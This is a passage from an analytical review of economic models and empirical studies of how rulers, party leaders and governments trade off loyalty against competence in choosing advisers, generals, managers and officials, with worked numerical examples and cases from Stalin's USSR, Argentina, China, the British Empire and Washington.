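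Sparing defeated rivals can also be self-sustaining. If rulers do so, losing office is less dangerous, and they can risk appointing able advisers. Egorov and Sonin point to nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once. But there is always another equilibrium in which every ruler executes defeated rivals, because a ruler who expects to be killed if she loses power gains nothing by sparing them. The model doesn't determine which pattern a country will follow.

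Egorov and Sonin use this trade-off to explain disasters such as Putin's invasion of Ukraine. In their account, Putin's inner circle stayed loyal but could not warn him that the war would go badly, because he had spent years choosing advisers who were unlikely to betray him. The 2011 model leaves out this drawback of mediocre advisers, since its vizier only judges attackers.

### What happens when the premises change

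The 2011 model also understates the harm incompetent viziers can do, because in it they never overlook a strong enemy. Their mistakes waste the ruler's money but don't put her in danger. In the 2026 model, a less able adviser also misses real threats, and a missed threat removes the ruler just as treason does. For example, a ruler whose adviser sees every danger but betrays her in 30% of them loses office in 30% of dangerous cases. If her adviser instead misses 25% of dangers and betrays her in 10% of those he sees, she loses office in 32.5% of dangerous cases (25% missed plus 7.5% betrayed). Choosing the less able adviser makes her safer only if it prevents more betrayals than it adds missed threats.

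Both models also let an agent's ability and his ties to the enemy vary independently. Egorov and Sonin note that their result would be stronger if able people tended to have closer ties to the opposition. The reverse seems just as possible, because able people whom a ruler has promoted for years may have more to lose from her fall than anyone else.

A vizier's price for treason depends on how much he trusts both the ruler's promise of a wage and the enemy's promise of a bribe. A ruler who makes her own promises more credible therefore solves only part of the problem. Whether supporters can trust a new leader is a central question in *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), and doubts about her word do lower the vizier's price. If the perfectly competent vizier with a wage of 10 thinks he has only an even chance of receiving it, his price falls from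 10 to 5. If he trusts the ruler completely but gives the enemy only an even chance of paying, his price rises to 20. An established ruler may therefore have an advantage over a challenger whom nobody has dealt with before.

The trade-off would remain even if the ruler's promises were fully credible. The 2011 model already assumes that she pays what she promised as long as she survives, and able viziers are still expensive. To make a perfectly competent vizier refuse every bribe up to 4, the ruler in the first row of the table would have to pay him 4 every time. After precautions, that would leave her with 14.5, less than the 15 she could get with no vizier. She would do better with a reward that is worth a lot to him and costs her little. Promising that he will succeed her seems to meet that description, but it gives him a reason to hope her rule ends soon.

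Relying on two advisers can help more. In an extension of the 2026 model, an adviser profits from treason only if his colleague commits it too. Suppose two perfectly competent advisers each earn 10 and each thinks the other is equally likely to stay silent or warn the ruler. Neither will then betray her for less than 20, twice the bribe a single adviser would require. She can therefore appoint abler people, although higher stakes still push her towards less able ones. The protection works only if she acts on a warning from either adviser, which leads to more false alarms. If each adviser independently mistakes half of all weak enemies for strong ones, she will take needless precautions against three quarters of them.

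The effect of a stronger enemy depends on what the traitor plans to do. The vizier joins the attacker, so he has more reason to betray the ruler when the attacker is likely to win. With θ at 0.5 and a wage of 10, his price falls from 15 to about 11.3 if the share of strong enemies rises from 50% to 80%. But McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a general who wants power for himself has to overthrow the government and then defeat the state's enemy. If he has an 80% chance of seizing power and a 50% chance of beating the enemy afterwards, his chance of doing both is only 40%. In their model, strong external threats therefore make armies more loyal.

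A ruler also has to fear a different kind of ability when the agent himself may take her place. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model of this threat that he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja. They also ask whether the ruler would want a right-hand man, whereas the 2011 model assumes she has one. A ruler too incompetent to be confident of winning a contest for power may recruit nobody, as Gehlbach says of Idi Amin in Uganda. Most rulers who do recruit avoid both the least and the most able candidates. More competent rulers can work with more competent agents, and Gehlbach's example is Kemal Atatürk, who relied on the talented İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years in power.

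This is work in progress, and the cases of Amin and Atatürk illustrate its results but do not test them. Still, it adds the idea that the danger from an able agent may depend on the principal's own ability. The 2011 model cannot show this because it includes no measure of the ruler's ability.

In all of these models, betrayal depends on what the agent would gain from it, and a vizier whom no enemy would employ has little to gain. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime.

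## Outside options and agents who survive their leader's fall

An army that expects to survive a change of regime has less reason to prevent one, and so does any agent who could find another good position after the principal falls. An agent's outside option is what he can expect after that fall, and able agents usually have better outside options. A ruler therefore has a second reason to hesitate before empowering them. Unlike the problem with the vizier, this reason doesn't depend on what the agent knows about her enemies.

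### Ministers whom the next ruler would hire

In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) models a subordinate who carries out a task such as economic policy and also chooses how loyal to be. His loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival, while his competence affects only the task. If the dictator falls, the subordinate loses his job, but a later dictator may hire him. Zakharov shows that less competent subordinates are more loyal.

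To see why, suppose that a finance minister's post is worth 10 to him. The next ruler would hire an able minister with a probability of 60% and a mediocre one with a probability of 10%, so if the present ruler falls, the able minister loses 4 on average and the mediocre one loses 9. Raising the present ruler's chance of surviving the year by *s* takes effort, which is a burden of 20*s*² to the minister. He stops where the burden of a little more effort would equal the loss it prevents, which is at *s* = (his average loss)/40. The able minister therefore adds 10 percentage points to her chance of survival and the mediocre one adds 22.5. If her chance would be 70% without help, it rises to 80% with the able minister and 92.5% with the mediocre one.

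Whether ability is worth that risk depends on how much she cares about the future. Suppose each year in office is worth 10 to her with the mediocre minister. If she values next year 90% as much as this one, she should hire the able minister only if he makes each year worth at least 16.7. If she values next year only 30% as much, 10.5 is enough. In Zakharov's full model, too, patient dictators hire incompetent subordinates more often. The model also implies that dictators who care about economic performance hire better people and lose power sooner, so longer tenures do not go with better economic performance.

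The argument depends on the next ruler valuing ability and not holding past service against anyone. If every new ruler permanently dismissed all her predecessor's ministers, the able minister would lose 10 like everyone else, and he would work just as hard as they would to keep the current ruler in power.

### Campaign managers who quit

An agent with outside options may also leave before the leader falls. Dessein and Garicano (2025) study this in election campaigns in *La Cordata*. "Cordata" is Italian for a roped party of climbers, and also for a political network. In their model, loyalty means staying when the news is bad.

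Two party leaders compete for office, and each hires one campaign manager, who is either able or mediocre. Midway through, a poll or a scandal shows which side is ahead, and each manager decides whether to stay. If a manager quits after bad news, his leader can't replace him and loses. The winner's manager gets a government post, and the loser's gets nothing. An able manager who quits has another job available, but a mediocre one doesn't, so he always stays.

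Let *G* be the cumulative distribution of the luck that remains after the news, *W* the value of the government post and *ω* the value of the other job. *H* − *L* is the difference in skill, and *δ* is the size of the news. Against a rival with a mediocre manager, an able manager stays after bad news if

G(H − L − δ) × W ≥ ω

Suppose luck is uniformly distributed and an able manager gives his leader a 55% chance of beating a rival with a mediocre manager. Good news raises that chance by 25 percentage points, and bad news lowers it by 25. The manager gets a government post worth 10 to him if his leader wins, or he can quit for another job worth 4. After bad news, the leader has a 30% chance of winning, so staying is worth only 3 to the manager and he quits. After good news, the chance is 80%, so he stays. If good and bad news are equally likely and the leader loses whenever the manager quits,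 the leader wins only 40% of the time.

| The leader's chance of winning | Rival hires a mediocre manager | Rival hires an able manager |
|---|---|---|
| She hires a mediocre manager | 50% | 60% |
| She hires an able manager | 40% | 50% |

Each leader does better with a mediocre manager whatever her rival does, so both hire one. This doesn't hurt either leader, since each still wins half the time, but it hurts voters because the winner's manager ends up in government.

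If the other job were worth less than 3, the able manager would stay and both leaders would want him. Polls also affect whether he stays. With the other job worth 4, he stays unless bad news lowers his side's chance of winning by more than 15 points. More predictive polls therefore make loyalty more valuable. Dessein and Garicano suggest that shorter campaigns would bring abler people into politics because they reveal less along the way, but voters would also learn less about the candidates.

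A leader may even hire a manager who she knows will quit after a setback. If the other job is worth between 2.5 and 3, an able manager quits after a setback when the rival's manager is also able, because his chance of winning is then only 25%. Both leaders hire able managers anyway. If one of them switched to a mediocre manager, her rival's able manager would have a 30% chance of winning after a setback and would stay in the race. She would then win only 45% of the time.

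Leaders have more reason to choose loyalists when a race is close. If one side has a head start worth 30 points, and the other job is again worth 4, both leaders choose able managers. The favourite's able manager has at least a 55% chance of winning even after bad news, so he stays. The underdog loses after bad news whoever she hires, but after good news she has a 45% chance with an able manager and 40% with a mediocre one, if her rival's manager is able. Adding candidates also favours loyalists, because each side's chance is smaller and an able manager gives up more readily.

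Dessein and Garicano's examples include Bruno Le Maire, who advised François Fillon in the French presidential campaign of 2017. He resigned after Fillon confirmed that he would keep running while under investigation, and later became finance minister under the winner, Emmanuel Macron. Le Maire had a good outside option, but he may also have objected to working for a candidate under investigation, and the model offers no way to separate the two motives.

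### Why a bonus may not be enough

A party leader has little to offer agents except office, but a start-up founder can pay them. Dessein and Garicano let each leader offer a bonus for winning and find that loyalists can still be the better choice.

Suppose a founder is competing with one rival for a market worth 100, with the same odds as before. An able engineer would raise her chance of winning by 5 points, which is worth 5 to her. His other job is worth 4. If he could commit to staying, she would need to pay him only 4 on average and should hire him. But he can leave after bad news, when the chance of winning is 30%, so a bonus paid only if she wins has to be at least 4/0.3, or about 13.3. With him, she wins 55% of the time, so the bonus costs her about 7.3 on average. That is more than the 5 he adds, so she hires a mediocre engineer, who needs no bonus because he has no other job offer.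 Against a rival who also has a mediocre engineer, she would hire the able one only if the market were worth more than about 147.

The model rules out some cheaper arrangements. The bonus can't depend on the news, and the engineer can't pay for his job in advance. A payment for staying to the end would also help, but only if the founder could tell whether the engineer was still trying, because Dessein and Garicano allow for quiet quitting, where someone keeps the job but stops making an effort.

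Quitting also affects which jobs loyalists get. If a team can repeat its early tasks but has only one attempt at the last one, it would normally give the last task to its ablest agent. If that agent might quit after bad news, the leader may do better to give the last task to a loyalist and use the abler agent on work that someone else can redo. A leader who puts a mediocre loyalist in the most critical post therefore doesn't necessarily undervalue ability.

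She can also make defeat less harmful to the people who stay. Suppose she promises the able campaign manager that she will run again and rehire him. A second campaign would be worth 6 to him, the average of 8 after good news and 4 after bad news. Since he has a 70% chance of losing this one, he stays if he thinks the promise has more than about a 24% chance of coming true. But she then has to keep him even if his ability declines. If she drops him, later managers will expect the same treatment and leave at the first setback.

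### Armies that stand aside

In the traditional view, outside threats push rulers to favour competence over loyalty in their armies. An army strong enough to protect the government is also strong enough to overthrow it, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A ruler in little danger can keep her army weak, but one with a dangerous enemy has to accept the risk of a coup.

McMahon and Slantchev reject the last step, because a general who takes power inherits the enemy. In their model, an army with resources *m* under a general of competence θ beats an opponent of strength *n* with probability θ*m*/(θ*m* + *n*). The ruler's own defences have strength 1. A general who takes over and then beats the enemy gets 1, while one who stays loyal and beats the enemy gets a smaller benefit *b*. A coup costs him *c*. He stays loyal if

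(chance of beating the enemy) × (chance that a coup succeeds − b) ≤ c

Let θ be 1, *b* 0.5 and *c* 0.1. A general with resources of 4 would succeed in a coup 80% of the time. He would beat an enemy of strength 10 only 29% of the time, so the left-hand side is about 0.09 and he stays loyal. Against an enemy of strength 1, the left-hand side is 0.24 and he attempts a coup.

The ruler has a problem when the general knows how strong the enemy is and she doesn't. If she gives him 4 and the enemy turns out to be weak, he turns on her. If she gives him 1.8, he is loyal in both cases but beats the strong enemy just 15% of the time. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats, more than the threats themselves, makes armies dangerous.

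They also deny that rulers should prefer mediocre generals. Competence and resources enter the formula only as a product, so a general with twice the competence and half the resources is as effective in battle and as dangerous in a coup, at half the cost. The ruler should therefore hire the more competent general and cut his budget. This objection is strong as long as a coup is the only form of disloyalty.

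Paine argues that an army can betray its ruler without staging a coup. It can decline to put down a rising and let the rebels win, so it doesn't have to beat them. A competent army that expects to outlast the ruler may prefer this, and cutting its budget might not help the ruler if the new government would still want its officers.

Suppose an army's position under the present ruler is worth 10. Fighting the rebels reduces its payoff by 3 whether it wins or loses, and if it loses, it also loses its position. A competent army would win 90% of the time, which makes fighting worth 6. If it expects a position worth 8 under the new government, it stands aside. A weaker army, recruited for its personal ties to the ruler, would win only 60% of the time, which makes fighting worth 3. But it expects a position worth only 1 under a new government, so it fights. The ruler therefore survives 60% of the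 time with the weaker army and never with the competent one.

If the rebels are instead revolutionaries who intend to destroy everyone in the old elite, including officers, the competent army can expect nothing from them, so it fights and saves the ruler 90% of the time. Paine concludes that only radical movements of this kind make a competent army loyal. In an earlier version of the argument, *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, Paine held that less radical threats create no trade-off between loyalty and efficiency, because armies with personal ties to the ruler are so much more willing to repress them.

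### Deputies who want the top job

An able deputy may not need another employer if he can take over himself. Gehlbach and his co-authors presented their model of this threat, *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, in the conference session *Models of Autocracy* (2026) of the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics. In an earlier abstract, *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) observed that economists normally take for granted who is the principal and who is the agent, whereas in a dictatorship the agent may reverse the roles.

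Competent agents bring the ruler more income and are more dangerous to her. They also have more to gain from a coup, because they would be better at preventing the next one. As a rough illustration, suppose a coup succeeds half the time and leaves the deputy with nothing if it fails. A competent deputy could hold power long enough to collect 100, so the ruler has to give him 50 to keep him loyal. A mediocre deputy, whom someone else would soon overthrow, could collect only 40, so she has to give him only 20.

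If the able deputy adds 60 to the ruler's income, she gains 10 by employing him. Suppose the country then finds oil, and the income from holding office doubles. The deputy could now collect 200 by seizing power and needs 100 to stay loyal, but he still adds only 60, so she is better off with no deputy. A ruler skilled enough to limit a coup's chance of success to 25% could keep him loyal for 50 and still gain 10.

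These numbers fit both Gehlbach's finding that rulers are more likely to do without a deputy when office brings in a lot of money and his contrast between Amin and Atatürk. His example of a ruler who chose someone of middling ability is Stalin, whose right-hand man, Vyacheslav Molotov, was less brilliant than Trotsky but not quite the mediocrity Trotsky called him.

### Rulers with no safe way out

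The ruler has an outside option too. In Egorov and Sonin's model of repression, she chooses a less able adviser when that option gets worse.

A ruler with more to lose from a fall may prefer a more loyal adviser to a more able one. Suppose that with an able adviser she loses 12% of the challenges to her power, and her average loss from needless precautions is 2. With a less able but more loyal adviser, she loses 10% of challenges, and her average loss from precautions is 4. The loyal adviser reduces her risk by 2 percentage points but adds 2 to her losses from precautions, so she should prefer him if she would lose more than 100 by falling from power. She therefore keeps the able adviser if she would lose only her office, worth 60, but replaces him if she would also lose her life, for a total loss of 160.

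Repression makes the higher figure permanent, because she can't undo a reputation for killing rivals. After the first execution, she no longer gains anything by sparing a defeated rival, so she executes every one. For the rest of her rule she relies on less able advisers, who may also mislead her on questions where nobody is considering betraying her.

Egorov and Sonin note that Putin gave as many as seven of his former bodyguards high government positions. That fits their account, although a ruler who preferred familiar company might do the same. They first circulated the theory in April 2023, fourteen months after the invasion of Ukraine, so it can't be credited with predicting the war. They also discuss an apparent exception, Francisco Franco, who brought in technocrats to reform the Spanish economy in 1957–59, well into his rule, but only after repression had fallen drastically.

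### What happens when the threat grows

These models differ on whether danger should make a principal choose ability or loyalty. Even Dessein and Garicano reach opposite answers in two versions of their work. *Loyalty in Tournaments* (Dessein and Garicano, 2023) includes an extension in which a follower may challenge the leader for her position, so the leader has to win a contest inside her party as well as the election.

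Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of surviving the internal contest with an able follower and a 95% chance with a mediocre loyalist. In a close election, she wins 60% of the time with the able follower and 45% with the loyalist, so her chance of surviving both contests is 48% with the able follower and about 43% with the loyalist. If she is far ahead, her election chances rise to 95% and 90%, and her overall chance is 76% with the able follower and about 86% with the loyalist. A safe lead therefore favours the loyalist, whereas in the 2025 model it favoured the able manager.

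| Model | What a disloyal agent does | Effect of greater danger on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Egorov and Sonin, 2011 | Joins the enemy | A richer enemy favours a less able agent |
| Dessein and Garicano, 2025 | Quits | A closer race favours a less able agent |
| Dessein and Garicano, 2023 extension | Challenges the leader | A closer race favours an abler agent |
| McMahon and Slantchev | Seizes power, then faces the enemy | A known threat makes a strong army safer, and able officers are always better |
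| Paine | Seizes power or lets the rebels win | Only a threat to the whole elite makes an able army loyal |
| Egorov and Sonin, 2026 | Hides the danger from the ruler | A ruler with more to lose chooses a less able agent |

Zakharov's result turns on the ruler's patience, and the threat in Gehlbach's model comes only from the deputy, so neither belongs in this comparison.

Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the enemy would do with the agent. McMahon and Slantchev's general has to fight whoever threatens the state, while Paine's can come to terms with them. Able officers should therefore be safer to employ when the threat is a foreign invader who would dissolve the army, and less safe when it is a moderate opposition that would let them keep their posts. A ruler who faces both threats has no reason to expect the same army to be reliable against both.

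The models' disagreement about weak leaders is harder to resolve. In the vizier model, a ruler whose enemy has greater resources chooses a less able agent. In Dessein and Garicano's model, a candidate who is a clear underdog chooses an abler manager, because after bad news she will lose whether or not he stays. The predictions differ partly because this candidate loses nothing when her manager leaves, while a disloyal vizier could deprive a weak ruler of years in power she might otherwise have had.

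## Evidence from rulers, armies and public agencies

Records of real appointments could help decide between these models, but neither loyalty nor competence is easy to measure. An official proves loyal or disloyal only when he has the chance to act against his superior and something to gain from it, and most officials are never in that position. Competence is hard to judge from results, because a general's victories also depend on his troops, his enemy and luck. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, usually schooling, exam results or experience for competence, and a personal connection to whoever makes the appointment for loyalty.

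Egorov and Sonin support their vizier model with figures that the historians Nikita Petrov and Konstantin Skorkin compiled on the people who ran Stalin's secret police, the NKVD. In 1934, 41% of them had less than seven years of schooling, and in 1937 the share was still 37%.

These figures are consistent with Stalin preferring mediocre policemen, but they don't show that he sacrificed ability for loyalty. Many Soviet officials of that generation had little schooling, and the Communist Party had its own reasons to favour recruits from workers' and peasants' families. To know whether the police chiefs were unusually weak, we would have to compare them with the other people Stalin could have appointed. The figures also don't measure loyalty. Stalin had many of these men shot in the purges of the late 1930s, so he evidently didn't trust them much, even though they had little schooling.

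### Argentina's secret police

A better test would cover everyone who could have been chosen and measure their ability before the choice. Scharpf and Gläßel's *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* does this for Argentina, where an army unit called Intelligence Battalion 601 directed the surveillance, kidnapping and killing of thousands of people between 1975 and 1983. The unit's officers came from the regular army, so Scharpf and Gläßel could compare the 152 who served in it with the rest of a pool of 4,287 officers. They measured ability by each officer's rank in his class at the military academy.

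An infantry officer with otherwise average characteristics had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion if he had graduated top of his class and a 9% chance if he had graduated last. Scharpf and Gläßel call this a 360% increase, but the second figure is 3.6 times the first, which is an increase of 260%. The estimates are fairly imprecise, ranging from 2% to 4% for the best graduates and from 5% to 14% for the worst. Still, the link between class rank and service holds when they allow for an officer's age, branch of the army and training under earlier military governments.

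Some rulers seem to look for weak officers. Scharpf and Gläßel quote a Greek military policeman who said of his service's recruitment, "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities." But they explain the Argentine case mainly by the officers' own career incentives. The army discharged men whom it repeatedly passed over for promotion, and weak graduates rarely got the advanced training that led to senior posts. Secret police work was unpleasant enough to put off officers with better prospects, so a man whose career had stalled could use it to stand out. Many members of the secret police battalion later gained places at the army's staff college.

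Officers could state each year where they wanted to serve, and the general staff decided. The figures would be the same if the worst graduates had applied 3.6 times as often as the best and the staff had accepted the same share of both. The data therefore can't show whether the regime preferred weak officers or whether weak officers were just more likely to want the job.

The result for the junta may have been much the same, since it got secret policemen who had few other ways to advance, and in Zakharov's model such people work hardest to keep their ruler in power. But Scharpf and Gläßel do not measure whether these officers were more loyal than others or worse at secret police work. Class rank mostly reflected academic results and military leadership, which may matter less for spying on civilians than for commanding a brigade.

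### Chinese generals

Evidence on whether danger changes a ruler's choice comes mainly from China. Mattingly (2022), in *How the Party Commands the Gun*, studied 674 officers who served as deputy commander, deputy political commissar or higher in one of the army's main commands between 1978 and 2019. He counts an officer as tied to a top leader if the two had served in the same military region or district. As governor of Fujian, for example, Xi Jinping sat on regional defence committees, where he would have met a deputy chief of staff named Wang Jiaocheng. After becoming leader, Xi gave Wang command of a military region.

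Mattingly then asks which officers became full members of the party's Central Committee, a body of about 200 people that helps choose the top leadership.

| Officer's characteristic | Chance of full membership without it | Chance with it | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to a top leader | 21% | 41% | 15 points |
| College or military academy training | 16% | 29% | 9 points |
| Combat experience after 1949 | 19% | 50% | 24 points |

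Mattingly concludes that loyalty to individual leaders matters most. In his own estimates, however, the gap between officers with and without combat experience is larger than the gap between those with and without a personal tie, both before and after he controls for other differences between officers. Chinese leaders seem to have wanted both qualities and often found them.

China's leaders appear to have favored loyal generals when they faced threats at home and experienced ones when the threat was foreign. Mattingly identifies two party congresses that took place amid serious domestic threats. The first, in 1987, was held between two waves of student protest, and the second, in 2012, soon after the fall of Bo Xilai, a politician who had campaigned openly for power. In those periods, 39% of the generals on the Central Committee had a tie to a top leader, compared with 21% at other times.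 Around the 1997 congress, when China was in a tense confrontation with the United States over Taiwan, 23% of the generals had fought in Vietnam, compared with 6% at other times.

The first pair of figures fits the vizier model, in which a ruler with stronger enemies at home picks safer people. The second pair may partly reflect age. Officers in Mattingly's data became deputy commanders at 55 on average, and an officer who was 37 during the 1979 war with Vietnam turned 55 in 1997, so more combat veterans may have reached the Central Committee around then because they were the right age. Mattingly also compares the promotion chances of eligible officers with and without combat experience, which is less open to this objection, and again finds that experience counted for more under foreign threat.

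The comparison depends on three congresses, so it matters a great deal which periods count as dangerous. In *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, Jetter and Swasito (2024) reproduced the main results from the version published in 2024. When they used other data to identify years of domestic threat, the results changed in size and even in sign. The findings on foreign threats also varied in strength but held up better. In *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)*, Mattingly questions the quality of the alternative data and argues that identifying threats requires detailed knowledge of the country. He may well be right about 1987 and 2012, but the domestic result would then depend on one scholar's judgment of two episodes.

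Ties are also an imperfect measure of loyalty, because a leader who has worked with an officer knows more about his ability as well as his reliability. Mattingly's data show that leaders promoted more of the people they knew, but not that those people were worse soldiers than the ones they passed over.

Among China's civilian leaders, connections and ability seem to reinforce each other in promotions. In *Political Selection in China* (2015), the economists Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim found that strong economic growth in a province raised its leader's chances of promotion more if he had a connection to a top politician. They argue that the connection makes the provincial leader loyal, so the top politician can promote someone able with little risk of being ousted by him. The pattern was stronger when the provincial leader was much younger than his patron, perhaps because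 a younger man can wait for the patron to retire.

If this is right, a ruler who checks loyalty first can then choose for competence. Promoting only people with ties to her could still mean less able appointees, because she would have fewer candidates, but the loss would be small if she knew enough able people.

An asset that helps a politician rise can count against him near the top. *Networks of coercion* (Jost and Mattingly, 2025) maps ties between China's civilian leaders and 34,140 military officers from 1927 to 2014. Civilians with strong military ties were more likely to reach the Central Committee but less likely to reach the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that runs the country. The disadvantage was greatest for people outside the leader's own network. Military ties are not competence, but they can help a politician do his job or oust someone else from theirs. Leaders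 seem to have tolerated these ties until the politician came within reach of the top post.

Xi's later record is harder to interpret. Mattingly's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA* uses data on more than 12,000 appointments to show that factions became less important in the Chinese army under Xi. A secure leader may need personal ties less. Xi may also have had fewer old acquaintances left to promote, since he had last held a provincial post in 2007.

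Xi has also removed many senior officers. China Leadership Monitor describes two waves of purges that reached the highest levels and mainly removed people involved in procurement and personnel. It says Xi rarely dismissed operational commanders, possibly because he needed their expertise and they had less control over money and promotions. Later cases fit this pattern less well. In October 2025 China's defence ministry announced the expulsion of nine senior officers, including the commander of the forces facing Taiwan. In January 2026 it announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior general, who had fought against Vietnam and whom many observers had considered an ally of Xi.

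The official charges mostly concern corruption and breaches of party discipline, and outsiders cannot tell how far they reflect doubts about loyalty. The promotions that followed are also hard to interpret, because when a purge empties several posts at once, the leader may have to promote whoever is next in line. The Strategist's *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control* points out that many vacancies went to the existing deputies because officers born after 1970 had not yet moved into the highest posts.

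### Colonial governors and naval captains

Two studies of British patronage reached opposite results, although the same economist, Guo Xu, worked on both.

Xu's *The Costs of Patronage* (2017) uses data on all 456 governors of 70 British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930, the minister for the colonies could appoint whomever he liked. Xu counts a governor as connected to the minister if they shared ancestors, were both aristocrats, or had attended the same elite school or university. Governors served fixed terms of six years, but ministers lasted only about three on average, so a governor could start his term unconnected to the minister and become connected when, for example, a distant cousin took over the post.

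This lets Xu compare the same man in the same colony with and without a connection. Before 1930, a governor raised 4% less revenue a year when he was connected to the minister, mainly because he collected less in customs duties. He also invested less. Yet connected governors got posts that paid 10% more. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*, much of the lost revenue came from tax exemptions for the settler elite. The pay and revenue gaps disappeared after an independent board began to oversee appointments in 1930.

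A change of minister in London could not make a governor less able, so the 4% loss must come from how he behaved. A friend in London probably gave him less reason to fear for his next posting and made it easier to grant favours to local settlers. If so, the connection made him less loyal, in that he served the Colonial Office's interests less reliably, even if he and the minister were on excellent terms. A personal tie is evidence of loyalty only if the agent has something to lose by neglecting the work. The minister may, however, have cared more about helping his friends than about customs revenue, in which case the governor was serving him well at the public's expense.

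Xu finds that patronage also put the wrong people in some posts. He uses the six-year rotation of governors to predict when a connected governor would be appointed, regardless of conditions in the colony. Each additional year under a connected appointment reduced revenue growth over the governor's term by 13 percentage points. Xu attributes this loss partly to poorer selection. Places that spent longer under connected governors before 1930 also collected less tax in 2010, but that comparison depends on stronger assumptions because much else happened to these countries in between.

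Patronage seems to have worked in the Royal Navy. *Patronage for Productivity* (Voth and Xu, 2019) examined the battle records of more than 5,800 officers promoted between 1690 and 1849. The promoted relatives of admirals performed better than other promoted officers, whereas they would have performed worse if admirals had favoured them regardless of merit. A likely explanation, set out in Voth and Xu's *Patronage and performance in the age of sail*, is that people in power sometimes know more about the abilities of family members and can use that knowledge to choose good officers. They can also use their discretion to promote incompetent ones, and some admirals chose much better than others.

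A later paper, Voth and Xu's *Legacy on Deck*, makes favouritism after promotion a less likely explanation. It found that the sons of naval officers captured about a third more enemy ships than officers from other families. Better equipment and easier assignments didn't account for the difference, and sons whose patron had died had the same advantage.

The two cases differ in what happened to a patron who chose badly. Everyone in the navy could see whether a captain had taken ships or lost his own. An admiral usually received a share of the prize money his captains won, so a useless captain cost him money, and he had little reason to fear that a brilliant one would overthrow him. Patrons in that position can use private knowledge to find able people. A minister in London, by contrast, knew little about a distant colony except what the governor told him, and he lost nothing personally if customs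 revenue fell by 4%.

### Appointees and career officials in Washington

American presidents fill some management posts with political appointees and leave others to career civil servants, so researchers can compare the two within one government. Between 2002 and 2008, President George W. Bush's budget office graded almost every federal programme on its planning, management and results. Lewis (2007) used these grades in *Testing Pendleton's Premise* to examine whether appointees make worse bureaucrats. According to press coverage quoted by Good Authority, the analysis covered more than 600 programmes run by 242 managers. The appointees had more education on average, but the programmes run by career officials scored significantly higher.

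The kind of competence matters. An early version of the study, reported in Nextgov's *Princeton study says federal careerists make better managers* (2005), found that experience in the agency and long service in government were associated with good management, while the appointees' degrees and varied careers were not. A president who judged loyal candidates by those credentials could think she was getting ability too, and still end up with weaker managers.

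Not every appointee is a loyalist, so *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012) separates appointees who came from the president's campaign or party from the rest. Across 1,016 programmes, those run by campaign or party appointees received lower grades than those run by other appointees or by career officials. To try to address doubts about the grades, Gallo and Lewis used a survey that asked federal managers how far the grades reflected real differences between programmes, and identified the programmes whose grades seemed reliable (Vanderbilt University, 2019).

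The grades could still mislead. A president may send loyalists to programmes that are already in trouble, or to programmes whose purpose she dislikes. In the second case, a low management grade could accompany exactly the policy she wanted. The graders could also be biased in either direction, since they worked for the same president as the appointees but many were career officials themselves. In the abstract reproduced in The Monkey Cage's *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013), Gallo and Lewis accept that these appointments bring the president political capital and arguably greater accountability.

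Keeping experienced officials who disagree with the president also has a downside. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and followed procurement officers, who manage government contracts, through changes of president. When an officer's party differed from the president's, cost overruns on the officer's contracts were 8% higher on average. The study again compares each officer with themselves, so experience can't explain the difference. Spenkuch and his co-authors suggest that the officers' morale fell and they became less committed to the agency's mission.

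Suppose an experienced officer's contracts normally run 100 million dollars over budget, but 108 million under a president from the other party. That president could replace the officer with someone who shares her politics, but this would lose money if the replacement's inexperience pushed the overruns above 108 million. The 8% increase therefore measures how much competence she should be willing to give up for political agreement in this kind of job, and it doesn't seem to be much.

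Gaining a superior who was closer to them had opposite effects on the performance of procurement officers and colonial governors, probably because only the governors could expect personal favours. A governor could count on a friend in London to protect or promote him. A procurement officer who voted for the president is one of many thousands of civil servants, so sharing the president's politics affects only how much the officer believes in the work.

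The United States is now changing the rules that protect such officials. In January 2025 President Trump revived a plan to move career posts that influence policy into a separate category, now called Schedule Policy/Career, whose holders are easier to dismiss. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, estimated that about 50,000 posts would move. Supporters argue that officials who shape policy should answer to an elected president, and critics argue that presidents will replace experienced people with loyalists. The 8% figure gives some support to the first argument, and the study by Gallo and Lewis gives some to the second. Neither settles the matter, because neither covers career officials who have become easier to dismiss. The procurement officers kept their protection throughout, and the campaign appointees had never been career officials.

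### Where the evidence finds a trade-off

The best support for a real trade-off comes from rulers who could lose power to their own side. According to figures Mattingly cites from the political scientist Barbara Geddes and her colleagues, coups accounted for 35% of the collapses of authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010, mass revolts for 25%, and foreign powers for less than 5%. A dictator who thinks only of survival should therefore worry more about his generals' loyalty than about their skill against a foreign army. Mattingly also cites Risa Brooks's work on Egypt, whose army fought better after political conflict within the regime declined.

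Insecurity does not always favour loyalists, however. Mattingly limits his argument to regimes that face no armed rebellion at home. He argues that soldiers need little skill to put down unarmed protesters, so a ruler can focus on whether they will obey. To fight an organized insurgency, she also needs a capable army, and she could lose power by choosing loyal but incompetent officers, just as she could through a coup.

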